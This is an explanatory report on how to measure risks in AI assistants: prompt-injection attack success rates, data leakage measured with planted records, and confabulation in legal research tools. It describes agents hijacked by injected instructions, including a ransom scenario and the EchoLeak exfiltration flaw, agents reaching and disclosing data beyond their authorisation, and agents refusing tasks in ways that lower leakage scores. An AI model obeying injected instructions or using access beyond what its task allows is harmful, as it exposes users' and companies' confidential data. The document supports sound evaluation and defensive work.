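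The setting in which an agent works can affect attack success rates more than the choice of model. In February 2026 Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.6, which the technology news site VentureBeat summarised. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Against an agent that operated a screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. A company using the model in both settings would have needed results for each.

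The success rate of attacks also depends heavily on the number of attempts, and the K-attempt formula can't replace a test with repeated attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for 100. The error grows because goals differ in difficulty.

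The table below gives newer results. The browser results for Claude Opus 4.8 come from Anthropic's card of May 2026, again as reported by VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the browser result for Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used for both models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the newest model in the series, describes its prompt-injection results as similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

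The OpenAI results come mainly from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI publishes the share of attacks that fail, so this report converts its 99.79% to an attack success rate of 0.21%. The figure for GPT-6 Sol, a sister model, comes from an October update reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

| Developer and setting | Attacks | Attempts per goal | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
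|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: browser | 129 scenarios | 1 | Off and on | Opus 4.8: 31.5% off, 0.5% on |
| Anthropic: browser | 129 scenarios | – | – | Opus 5: 0% |
| Anthropic: coding, tool use, computer use | Fixed set of 1,130, developed with Gray Swan and the US and UK institutes | 15 | – | Opus 4.8: 5.5%; Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Anthropic: coding, computer use | Anthropic's set of prompt-injection tests | – | Off | Opus 5.5: similar to Opus 5 or lower |
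| OpenAI: coding, tool use, computer use | Fixed set of 1,810 from Gray Swan's public contests | 15 | On for Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0%; GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| OpenAI: agents that read outside content | OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red | 1 | – | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77%; GPT-6 Astra: 0.21%; GPT-6 Sol: 2.87% |

A dash marks an unconfirmed detail, which is a reason for caution. Figures are broadly comparable only within a row, and even there with reservations. For example, OpenAI says safeguards were on for GPT-6 Astra in the contest test but doesn't give the setting for GPT-5.6 Sol, so safeguards could account for some of the improvement.

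The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra are not directly comparable. Both tests used attacks from Gray Swan, the same three settings and 15 attempts, but one set had 1,130 attacks and the other 1,810, and nobody has shown that the two sets are equally difficult.

The two browser rows show progress only if both results come from the same configuration. They list an attack success rate of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and zero for Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 also reached zero across all 129 scenarios when testers turned safeguards on and extended reasoning off. By the rule of three, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 2.3%.

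Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed the Astra card by less than eleven weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI had observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted which high-risk requests the new models refuse. Although jailbreaks differ from prompt injections, the regressions are a good reason not to assume that Astra's 8.5% also applies to GPT-6.2. Models with similar names can also have very different rates. On OpenAI's own test, attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra, assuming OpenAI didn't change the test between September and October.

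TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that none of these percentages is the probability of a breach in real use. That probability also depends on how many attacks the agent faces and what it can access.

### Why rates on a fixed set of attacks fall

Testers write or collect a fixed attack set once and then reuse it. An adaptive attacker studies the target system and changes attacks that fail. Fixed sets take little effort to use and give repeatable results, but those results stop being informative once engineers fit a defence to the set.

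For example, suppose that 20% of all possible injections work against the company's assistant, and that 30% of all possible injections resemble the 300 poisoned documents in its test. Engineers adjust the filter until it stops everything that resembles those documents. The test now gives a success rate of 0%, but the rate across all possible injections has fallen only from 20% to 14%, because 20% of the other 70% still work. An attacker who notices what the filter stops and avoids it still succeeds 20% of the time, as before.

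This can happen without anyone cheating. Engineers repair the failures they can see, and developers train models on attacks like those they test with. OpenAI both trained and tested GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker, GPT-Red. GPT-Red's success rate fell from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra, a factor of 18. The success rate of attacks from Gray Swan's contests fell by a factor of three, and converting the contest results to single attempts hardly changes the comparison. Fitting to GPT-Red's attacks may not fully explain the difference, because the tests also use different scenarios, but the outside test is the better guide to how Astra would fare against unfamiliar attacks.

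The way testers collect attacks can also exaggerate progress. For a separate jailbreak test, OpenAI instructed attacker models to defeat its earlier models, and it acknowledges that those models therefore score lower. A new model can score higher on such a set just because the attacks were not selected to defeat it. The contest attacks in the table may have the same problem, since they date from the first half of 2026, months before OpenAI released Astra.

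A fixed set of attacks eventually stops being informative. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models score near the limit, and Anthropic replaced an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason. According to the security company NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on one of the tests OpenAI dropped, which covered connections to outside services. But the same model failed on 27.0% of goals within 15 attempts on the contest attacks.

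By 2025 researchers had established that a defence which stops known attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) gives a recent example. A commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, each run ten times, while an independent researcher's tailored attack succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small sample. The results are compatible because the test put an upper bound on the failure rate only for attacks like those in its scenarios, and the tailored attack was not like them.

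Developers can delay the point at which a defence fits a fixed test set, although this does not make the set adaptive. OpenAI took half the prompts in its jailbreak test from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and holds public contests to collect new ones.

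Contests come closer to real attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model, but the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models. Choosing among the models therefore still requires an attack success rate and a stated level of attacker effort.

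In the contest, attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. If the company can't afford its own specialists, it should test with attacks that have succeeded against a strong model, because attacks that have only defeated weak models would make almost any current system look safe.

The company could use the fixed set after every update to check that old weaknesses haven't returned, and pay for an adaptive test before it lets the assistant do something new, such as make payments. An automated attacker can serve as a middle option, cheaper than the adaptive test, as long as the company doesn't also use it to tune the defence.

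### Counting unauthorised actions

A prompt-injection test should count the agent's unauthorized actions, not whether its text repeats the attacker's instruction. A judge that reads only the text can miss a successful attack, because an assistant may send a price list without authority and then write an ordinary summary of the offer.

One of OpenAI's tests shows how much a failure rate can depend on what counts as a failure. It gave an agent a browsing task and access to a simulated message board with planted messages that encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but took none of the specified harmful actions. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra's failure rate would be 27% if engagement counted as a failure, but it is 0% if only harmful actions count. Engineers may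 still find the engagement rate useful as an early warning, but it shouldn't be counted in an attack success rate.

Whether an action is unauthorised depends on the task. For example, an agent may email a supplier if the buyer requested it, but not if the instruction came from a hidden line of text. For each scenario, the tester therefore has to list the recipients, files and operations that the user's request covers, then compare the log with that list. Shaw's rescored runs showed that without such a list, legitimate uses of a tool count as successful attacks.

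The record should also distinguish between actions the agent attempted and actions that took effect. If the assistant tries to send the price list and an outgoing filter stops the message, the model has failed but the system has blocked the leak, so the system's attack success rate excludes that case. A separate count of stopped attempts shows how heavily the company depends on the filter and what would happen without it.

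### Task completion and wrongly blocked requests

If attack success rate is the only metric, a system that does nothing gets the best score. Suppose a company tests three versions of its assistant on 100 attacks and 200 legitimate requests.

| Version | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate tasks completed | Legitimate requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12 of 100 (12%) | 184 of 200 (92%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
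| With filter | 3 of 100 (3%) | 176 of 200 (88%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 100 (0%) | 0 of 200 (0%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

The version that refuses everything has a perfect security score but is useless. Of the other two, the one with the filter prevents nine of the twelve successful attacks but also blocks eight legitimate requests. Which of these two is better depends on how often attacks arrive and how much a blocked request disrupts the staff's work. A manager who saw only the first column would not know that the filter blocks legitimate requests.

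The completion rate and the share of wrongly blocked requests measure different things. Even without a filter, the assistant fails to complete 16 of the 200 tasks because it misunderstands a request or can't open a file. If completion drops after an update, the share of wrongly blocked requests shows whether the defence caused the drop or the model got worse at its work.

The company should also measure how often the assistant completes its task during attacks. When the buyer asks for a summary of a poisoned offer, the assistant should ideally ignore the hidden line and summarise the offer. An assistant that stops work whenever it sees a suspicious sentence would protect the price list, but any outsider could disrupt the purchasing department by planting such sentences.

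Measuring task completion also helps distinguish a secure agent from an incompetent one. CAISI's ransom scenario required the agent to find files, email them, delete the originals and the sent message, and write a demand. A weak agent might fail simply because it loses track of the steps. If the company replaces it with a more capable model, the attack could succeed even though the new model is no more likely to try to follow injected instructions.

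AgentDojo measures security and usefulness together, which pratikdhanave (2025), in *AgentDojo wins the Center for AI Safety SafeBench competition*, considers the right approach for agents in production. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that its cybersecurity filters will continue to block some harmless uses because it has chosen a wide safety margin. Those filters target misuse by users rather than prompt injection, but a filter against injections involves the same trade-off between security and usefulness.

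### Goals achieved within k attempts, by severity

Together, these reports support a particular form of attack success rate. For each level of severity, it is

goals achieved at least once within k attempts / goals tested

where an adaptive attacker makes the attempts and success means that an unauthorised action took effect.

The number of attempts, k, depends on the threat model. It might be ten for a supplier who could submit about ten files before someone in purchasing became suspicious, and far higher for the owner of a web page that the assistant reads every hour. The company should also state what the attacker can see between attempts, because an attacker who sees the assistant's replies can adapt much faster than one who can only wait for stolen data to arrive.

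Severity depends on what the agent's action would do, and the company has to assign it before the test. Sending a harmless email to an outsider might be minor, disclosing one internal document serious, and sending out the personnel folder severe. Severity does not depend on how clever the attacker is or what the victim does. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could expose data without any action by the user.

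OpenAI already publishes a breakdown by type of harm for a related test, in which agents met ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions in simulated workplaces. Adding the default policy, which tells GPT-6 Astra when to ask the user for confirmation, reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% and the overall rate of harmful outcomes from 3.4% to 3.0%. Data exfiltration (sending data to people who shouldn't have it) went from 4.3% to 4.5%, so the overall rate would have misled a company worried mainly about leaks.

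Splitting the success rate by severity makes each resulting rate less certain. Suppose the company tests 100 goals with ten attempts each, and 20 of the goals are severe. If the attacker achieves none of those 20, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 15% for severe goals. The limit depends on the number of severe goals, not on the 200 attempts. Testing 60 severe goals without a success would lower it to about 5%, so most of the testing budget should go to severe goals, even if minor ones are easier to write.

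## Data leakage measured with planted records

An attacker caused the leak when the assistant emailed the price list to an outsider, but data can also escape in ways an injection test would miss. If the company trained a model on its old emails, the model might memorise a customer's bank details and reproduce them for anyone who typed the right opening words. The assistant might show a document to the wrong employee, as it did when the trainee asked about salaries, or repeat one user's conversation to another. An agent might also send an outsider more than the task requires, with no attacker involved.

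These leaks need different measures. For memorised data, the tester measures how readily the model reproduces its training text. For documents and conversations, the tester checks whether they reach a user who has no right to them. For an agent, the tester must track everything it sends. All of these tests can use planted records, also called canaries, which are unique false records added to the data so that their later appearance proves a leak. A real record, such as a salary, is weaker evidence because the model might have guessed it or found it elsewhere.

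### A planted secret in the training data

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small text-prediction model on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the rest. They had stopped training when the model did best on unseen text, so excessive training was not the cause.

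To measure this kind of memorisation, the tester chooses a fixed format, such as "The access code is" followed by six digits, and fills in the digits at random. The tester inserts the sentence into the training data a set number of times, trains the model exactly as for real use, and computes the probability that the model gives to the sentence with each possible code. Ranking the codes from most to least likely gives the planted code's exposure:

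exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

There are 1,000,000 six-digit codes, and log₂ of 1,000,000 is about 19.93. If the planted code ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 19.93 − 9.97 (log₂ of 1,000), or about 10. An attacker who worked down the model's ranking would reach that code on guess 1,000, while an attacker without the model would need about 500,000 guesses on average. Each further point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed with the ranking, up to the maximum exposure of 19.93, when the code ranks first.

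A code that the model has never seen has a median exposure of 1 and about a one in 1,000 chance of reaching 10 by luck. A tester who plants 100 codes should expect about one of them to score 6.6 or more even if the model has memorised none of them, so a single high score among many is weak evidence of memorisation.

Carlini and colleagues applied the test to Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Google had trained the model on the emails of millions of users. The model showed no sign of having memorised phrases that appeared once in a billion training sequences. Even 10,000 insertions of a planted phrase raised its exposure only to 10, a level at which the researchers could not extract it.

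Exposure measures how highly a model ranks a planted secret among possible candidates, not how likely the model is to reveal it. In one experiment, a planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion candidates. But choosing the model's most likely digit at each step would not have produced it, because the number began with 2 and the model's most likely first digit was 0. A tester should therefore also record how often the model actually produces the secret.

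### How planting affects the result

A low exposure is reassuring only if real secrets appear in the training data in the same way as the planted ones. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, tested this at OpenAI by fine-tuning models (training existing models further on new examples). In one experiment, they planted four-digit codes in a set of bank customers' queries, and the highest possible exposure was 13.29.

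In one version, the customer's message contained the code and the model had to repeat it in the answer. Median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions, because the model had learned to copy the code rather than memorise it. In another version, the researchers blanked out the code in the message, so the model had to supply it from memory. Median exposure then reached the maximum by 16 repetitions. A company that planted codes only in the first way could wrongly conclude that its model memorises nothing.

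Timing also had a large effect. With eight repetitions, median exposure was 3.68 for codes that appeared in the first fifth of training and 13.29 for codes that appeared in the last fifth. When the training adjustments shrank over time, as is common, the order reversed, with medians of 8.76 for early codes and 1.32 for late ones.

Planted codes can also affect one another. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every planted code appeared four times, but their median reached the maximum when the data also included codes that appeared more often. A tester therefore can't measure the effect of four repetitions in a run that also includes codes repeated 64 times.

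In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found little interference between book passages, biographies and test questions they had planted in the same training data. This result is compatible with that of Schwarzschild and colleagues because Wei and colleagues compared different kinds of text in a model's initial training, whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues planted many secrets of the same format during fine-tuning.

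The biographies in *Hubble* also show that attackers can extract more when they already know more about a person. For biographies repeated 16 times, an attacker who knew most of the details could infer the missing ones from the larger model almost every time. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. If a company is worried about former colleagues, who know a lot about one another, it should give the tester most of the planted record and have them try to get the rest from the model.

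### The chance of extracting a text within n attempts

To calculate exposure, the tester has to list the alternatives to the secret, which is easy for a code but not for a paragraph from a contract. Probabilistic extraction instead measures how likely the model is to produce the text within a given number of attempts.

The usual test gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the exact original text. In this test the model always chooses the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so the result is yes or no. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the test missed a passage because one token of the original was the model's second choice. With the random sampling that most products use, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the passage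 on each attempt.

Without repeated sampling, the tester can calculate p, the chance that one attempt reproduces the whole text, by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. The K-attempt formula then gives the chance of obtaining the text at least once in K attempts. With p = 0.162, that chance reaches 95% at 17 attempts.

On 10,000 Enron emails, the usual test extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, while probabilistic extraction estimated that an attacker making many attempts could obtain up to 9.04%. The usual test can also overstate the danger when the attacker makes few attempts. If an email counts as extracted only when the attacker has at least a 50% chance of obtaining it, the rate doesn't reach 1.3% until the attacker makes more than 17 attempts per email. Hayes and colleagues found that the choice of test can also reverse a comparison between two models of similar size. They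 leave the number of attempts, n, for the tester to choose.

An exact match is too strict a test if output with a changed comma still reveals the secret. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data. The usual test extracted 0.61% of the passages, and probabilistic extraction found 1.42%. Allowing up to five token edits in a 50-token ending raised the rate to at least 2.57%.

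Short matches can overstate memorisation, because a capable model can complete a predictable sentence it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from before and after OLMo 2's training cutoff. The model correctly completed 7.54% of ten-token endings from its training data, but it would be expected to complete about 1.84% without memorising them. For 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. A planted random code avoids most of this problem because a model can't predict it from the patterns of ordinary language.

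The same study measures what a model has memorised separately from what an attacker can extract. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, judging by how much more likely the model was to produce its sentences than those of a later book by the same author. An attacker could extract only 12.3% of the book with near certainty within 100,000 attempts. A security team needs the extraction figure, measured with a number of attempts that matches its threat model.

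Commercial models can reproduce long texts too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered two whole novels nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model.

If a company connects a finished model to its documents but doesn't train the model on them, it has no reason to measure how well the model memorises them. It should focus its testing on what the system retrieves and sends.

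### Planted records behind access controls

Suppose the company adds a fictitious employee, Tobias Quennell, to the personnel folder, with a salary of 73,482 and an invented home address and disciplinary warning. No other document mentions him. Testers then ask the assistant about him from the accounts of a sales trainee and a warehouse manager, who aren't authorized to see the folder, and a personnel officer, who is.

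The personnel officer's account is the positive control. If the assistant can't find Quennell's salary even for her, testers can't conclude anything about access control from a trainee's failure to get it. Testers should mix direct questions, such as what Quennell earns, with ordinary tasks that could draw on the folder by accident, such as a request for a table of regional staff.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, a 2026 paper, points out that tests which clear the system's memory between tasks cannot detect information that carries over from one user to another. The personnel officer should therefore ask about Quennell first, and the trainee should ask later, without clearing the memory in between.

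Before the test, the company has to decide what counts as disclosure. It could score the assistant's replies to the trainee as follows.

| Reply to the trainee | Score |
|---|---|
| Quennell earns 73,482 | Full disclosure |
| Quennell earns a little under seventy-three and a half thousand | Full disclosure, paraphrased |
| Quennell earns between 70,000 and 80,000 | Partial disclosure |
| His pay is confidential, but he has had a disciplinary warning | Full disclosure of the warning |
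| Quennell earns 51,000 | No leak of the salary; confabulation |
| No information available | No disclosure |

A text search can find the exact salary in a reply, but a person or language model has to check for paraphrases. Partial disclosure is harder to score. If the planted record is a random code, the tester can calculate how much the reply narrows the possibilities. Revealing three digits of a six-digit code leaves 1,000 candidates out of 1,000,000, which helps an attacker about as much as an exposure of 10. A salary band has no such natural scale, so the company should decide in advance how to score one and report partial disclosures separately.

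Suppose 300 attempts produce six full disclosures and five partial ones. The leakage rate is 2% if only full disclosures count, and 3.7% if partial ones count too. If three of the full disclosures reveal one of Quennell's details and the other three reveal all of them, the assistant has fully disclosed 12 of 900 protected details, or 1.3%. All three percentages are correct, but a director who saw 2% one month and 1.3% the next might think the assistant had improved.

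For an agent, the tester also has to search its emails, forms, tickets and notes for the planted record. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) reports that agents overshared most often in tickets, where they tended to include everything they had seen even though the next person needed only a status or an instruction.

Some systems divide work among several agents that message one another. In *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark with 1,000 scenarios, these systems leaked data in 27.2% of final outputs, compared with 43.2% for single agents. Including messages between agents and shared memory raised the multi-agent figure to 68.9%. Whether the higher figure represents harm depends on who can read those channels. A salary in the agents' log has leaked if the trainee can open the log. If only the personnel department can open it, the log is a weakness to repair, and the company should count it separately.

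### Whether a disclosure suits its setting

Access controls can't always determine whether an agent should share information. An agent may rightly send an employee's salary to the payroll firm but not to a supplier, even though it has permission to read the salary in both cases. Under the principle of contextual integrity, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. For each task, a test of this principle needs a list of information the agent must share and a list of information it must withhold.

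*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) applied the related, simpler rule that web agents should use sensitive information only if the task requires it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude all tended to use some of it when they didn't need to. Running whole tasks was also a more realistic test than asking the models questions about privacy.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) used both lists to test 15 agents on 117 everyday scenarios with no attacker. In one scenario, an agent had to send a colleague the office supply items from a shopping list that also contained personal items. A text matcher looked for exact and near-exact disclosures, and a language model looked for paraphrases. The scorer accepted the language model's findings only if text in the agent's output supported them. Two people independently scored the outputs for a tenth of the scenarios and largely agreed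 with the automated results.

On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios. How often an agent completed the task was a poor guide to how often it leaked. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included it in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. These averages are better evidence of differences between the agents than of leakage in ordinary use, which they don't estimate because the researchers had searched for scenarios in which other agents leaked.

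An agent can lower its leakage rate by refusing scenarios, so Goel and Gurevych also divided the rate by the share of scenarios that the agent attempted. GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.6 leaked in similar shares of all scenarios (60.7% and 62.4%), but Kimi refused 22.2% of them and GPT-5.4-mini only 6.8%. Among attempted scenarios, Kimi leaked in 80.2% and GPT-5.4-mini in 65.1%. The adjusted rate can still favor an agent that refuses the riskiest scenarios, because the ones it attempts are easier.

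Another option is to count the tasks in which the agent was helpful and leaked nothing. *HEAMS* (2026) reports this measure for 729 tasks that tested how assistants use what they remember about people. The table compares an assistant with no memory, one that received all the stored data with each request, and one whose memory system, MilaMem, recalled only what the task needed.

| Share of tasks, except where stated | No memory | All data supplied | Recall limited to need |
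|---|---|---|---|
| Protected details leaked (share of details) | 1.2% | 50.8% | 16.7% |
| At least one leak | 2.9% | 69.0% | 31.8% |
| Helpful | 33.9% | 94.7% | 70.1% |
| Helpful, no leak | 33.2% | 29.1% | 46.0% |

The assistant without memory has the lowest leakage rate because it has almost nothing to leak, but it is helpful in only a third of tasks. The assistant with all the data is nearly always helpful but completes fewer tasks without a leak. The assistant with limited recall does best on the combined measure but still leaks in almost a third of tasks, which would be unacceptable for medical records.

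Leaks can also accumulate while the rate per task stays the same. CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, gives a model a synthetic person's profile and a series of tasks, such as writing to a landlord. Labels specify which details are inappropriate to share in each task (*Privacy Collapse*, 2026). Frontier models violated these labels at rates of up to 69%, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a longer test of a small model, Qwen3-4B. After 48 tasks, the model had inappropriately disclosed about 26% of the details at least once. A company whose assistant serves the same customers for years should track this cumulative share as well as the leakage rate per task.

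### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that could be exploited without any action by the user. Copilot draws on a user's emails, files and chats, and an outsider could have used the flaw to obtain confidential data that Copilot had access to. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, and Microsoft rated it critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no affected customers.

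Several reasonable measures would have missed this failure in Copilot. An exposure test would have found nothing, because the data were in mailboxes and files, not in the model's training data. A test in which a trainee asked for a closed document would also have found no leak, because Copilot was using the permissions of someone entitled to read the data, and the failure was in where the data could go. A count of known leaks would have been zero. A test with a fixed set of old injections could easily have given a low attack success rate, since the new attack got past the existing protections.

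A leakage rate under adaptive attack was the measure most likely to give a warning. Testers would have planted records in a mailbox, limited an attacker to sending email, and monitored every route by which data could leave, including traffic the user never sees. Such a test might still have missed the flaw if the attacker ran out of time or ideas. Customers could at least have estimated the possible damage beforehand by counting the sensitive records Copilot could reach.

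### Leakage rate and reachable data

Security teams often use "exposure" to mean the amount of sensitive data that a system can reach. "Reachable data" is a clearer term because this amount is unrelated to the exposure formula. A leakage rate measures how often a test makes the system disclose something, while reachable data limit how much it could disclose.

An agent can also reach far more data than its task requires. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes the sources an agent is authorised to use from those it can reach. A customer who asks an agent to return a product might supply only the item, the purchase date and the reason, but the agent can still open the full order history through the customer's account. When a web form had a field for information that the authorised sources didn't contain, agents often looked for it elsewhere. The rate of unauthorised disclosure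 averaged about 37% across the tests. Checking each form just before submission removed more than 96% of these disclosures.

Suppose the company compares two versions of its assistant and expects 1,000 attempts a year at obtaining confidential data. The narrow version can read one department's files, and the wide version can read the whole document store.

| | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
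| Sensitive records within reach | 500 | 100,000 |
| Leakage rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected leaks a year | 20 | 2 |
| Records disclosed, if each leak reveals one | 20 | 2 |
| Records disclosed, if each leak reveals a tenth of those within reach | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The last row counts a record again each time it leaks. The wide version leaks a tenth as often, but it may disclose 20 times as many records. Which version is worse depends on how much a typical leak reveals. The narrow version does more damage if the assistant gives out one salary at a time, but the wide version does more if an attacker can make it search and send in bulk. The company should therefore scatter planted records across the whole document store and count how many each successful attempt obtains, so that it can recognize a bulk leak. The records also differ in value, and researchers have begun to price leaks using synthetic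 personal data.

Measuring reachable data takes much less work than measuring a low leakage rate. By the rule of three, the company would need about 1,500 attempts without a leak to show that the wide version's rate is no higher than 0.2%, and it would have to repeat them after a major update. If the company has already labelled its sensitive files, an administrator needs only an afternoon to count the records that the assistant's account can open. If staff need only 5,000 of the 100,000 records, removing the assistant's access to the rest reduces the largest possible leak by 95%, even if the leakage rate stays the same.

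## Confabulation in legal research tools and what counts as an error

A planted salary makes most leaks easy to recognise, but confabulation is harder to score because an answer can be wrong in several ways. An assistant may misstate the leave policy, state it correctly but cite the travel policy, or cite a handbook section that doesn't exist. A company that counts only invented sections will report a much lower error rate than one that counts all three.

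The same choice underlies a dispute over AI tools for lawyers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three research tools and found that they confabulated on 17% to 33% of questions. The tools date from spring 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

### Three tools and 202 questions

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI searches only practical guides by the company's own lawyers. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first searches for relevant documents and then gives them to a language model along with the question.

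The vendors presented retrieval as a remedy for confabulation. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, wrote that its product "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues found no published evidence for any of these claims.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before the evaluation, so that they couldn't later pick the questions on which the tools failed. They ran Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI by 22 April and the Westlaw tool in late May. They reworded a few questions after registration, but excluding these lowers the three tools' rates by only one or two percentage points.

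| Category | Example | Questions | Lexis+ AI errors | Practical Law errors | Westlaw errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | What are the four fair use factors? | 80 | 16 (20%) | 11 (14%) | 27 (34%) |
| Specific to a place or time | Can a private litigant in the Eighth Circuit sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act? | 70 | 13 (19%) | 18 (26%) | 29 (41%) |
| False premise | Which case says that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels? | 22 | 4 (18%) | 1 (5%) | 5 (23%) |
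| Factual recall | In what year did a court decide a given case? | 30 | 1 (3%) | 4 (13%) | 5 (17%) |
| All | | 202 | 34 (17%) | 34 (17%) | 66 (33%) |

Without documents, GPT-4 made errors on 87 questions (43%), so retrieval probably helped. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence intervals for the error rates are about 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and 26% to 39% for Westlaw. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), which summarizes an earlier version of the journal article, puts Westlaw's error rate above 34%, but the rate calculated from the article's counts is 32.7%.

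### Correct answers and supporting sources

The researchers scored each response by hand, first for correctness. A single false statement made a response incorrect, even if the statement hardly mattered to the question. If a response was correct, they then checked whether the cited sources supported its main claims. They illustrate the outcomes with invented responses to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

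| Response | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No such right exists | Incorrect | Hallucination |
| The tool can't answer the question | Refusal | Incomplete |

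The answer that cites *Miranda* is the easiest error to miss. The statement is true and the case exists, so the error will get past both a reader who knows the law and a program that tests links. A lawyer who copied the answer into a brief would be citing a case that has nothing to do with the point. Magesh and colleagues consider errors hidden behind real citations potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because users can find them only by opening the source and understanding it.

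Three people did the first round of scoring. A fourth, working only from the written instructions, rescored 48 responses and agreed on the final label (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) for 85.4% of them, or 41. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.77 is good agreement for a task that requires legal judgement, and it implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of responses. But the scorers disagreed on one response in seven, so a gap of two or three points between tools would be weak evidence of a real difference.

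Counting whole answers also penalises long ones. Suppose each statement independently has a 2% chance of being false. By the K-attempt formula, an answer with ten statements has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with twenty has a 33% chance. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to match Westlaw's would raise its error rate from 17% to about 25%. Length could therefore explain roughly half the gap between the two tools' error rates.

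### The same answers under narrower definitions

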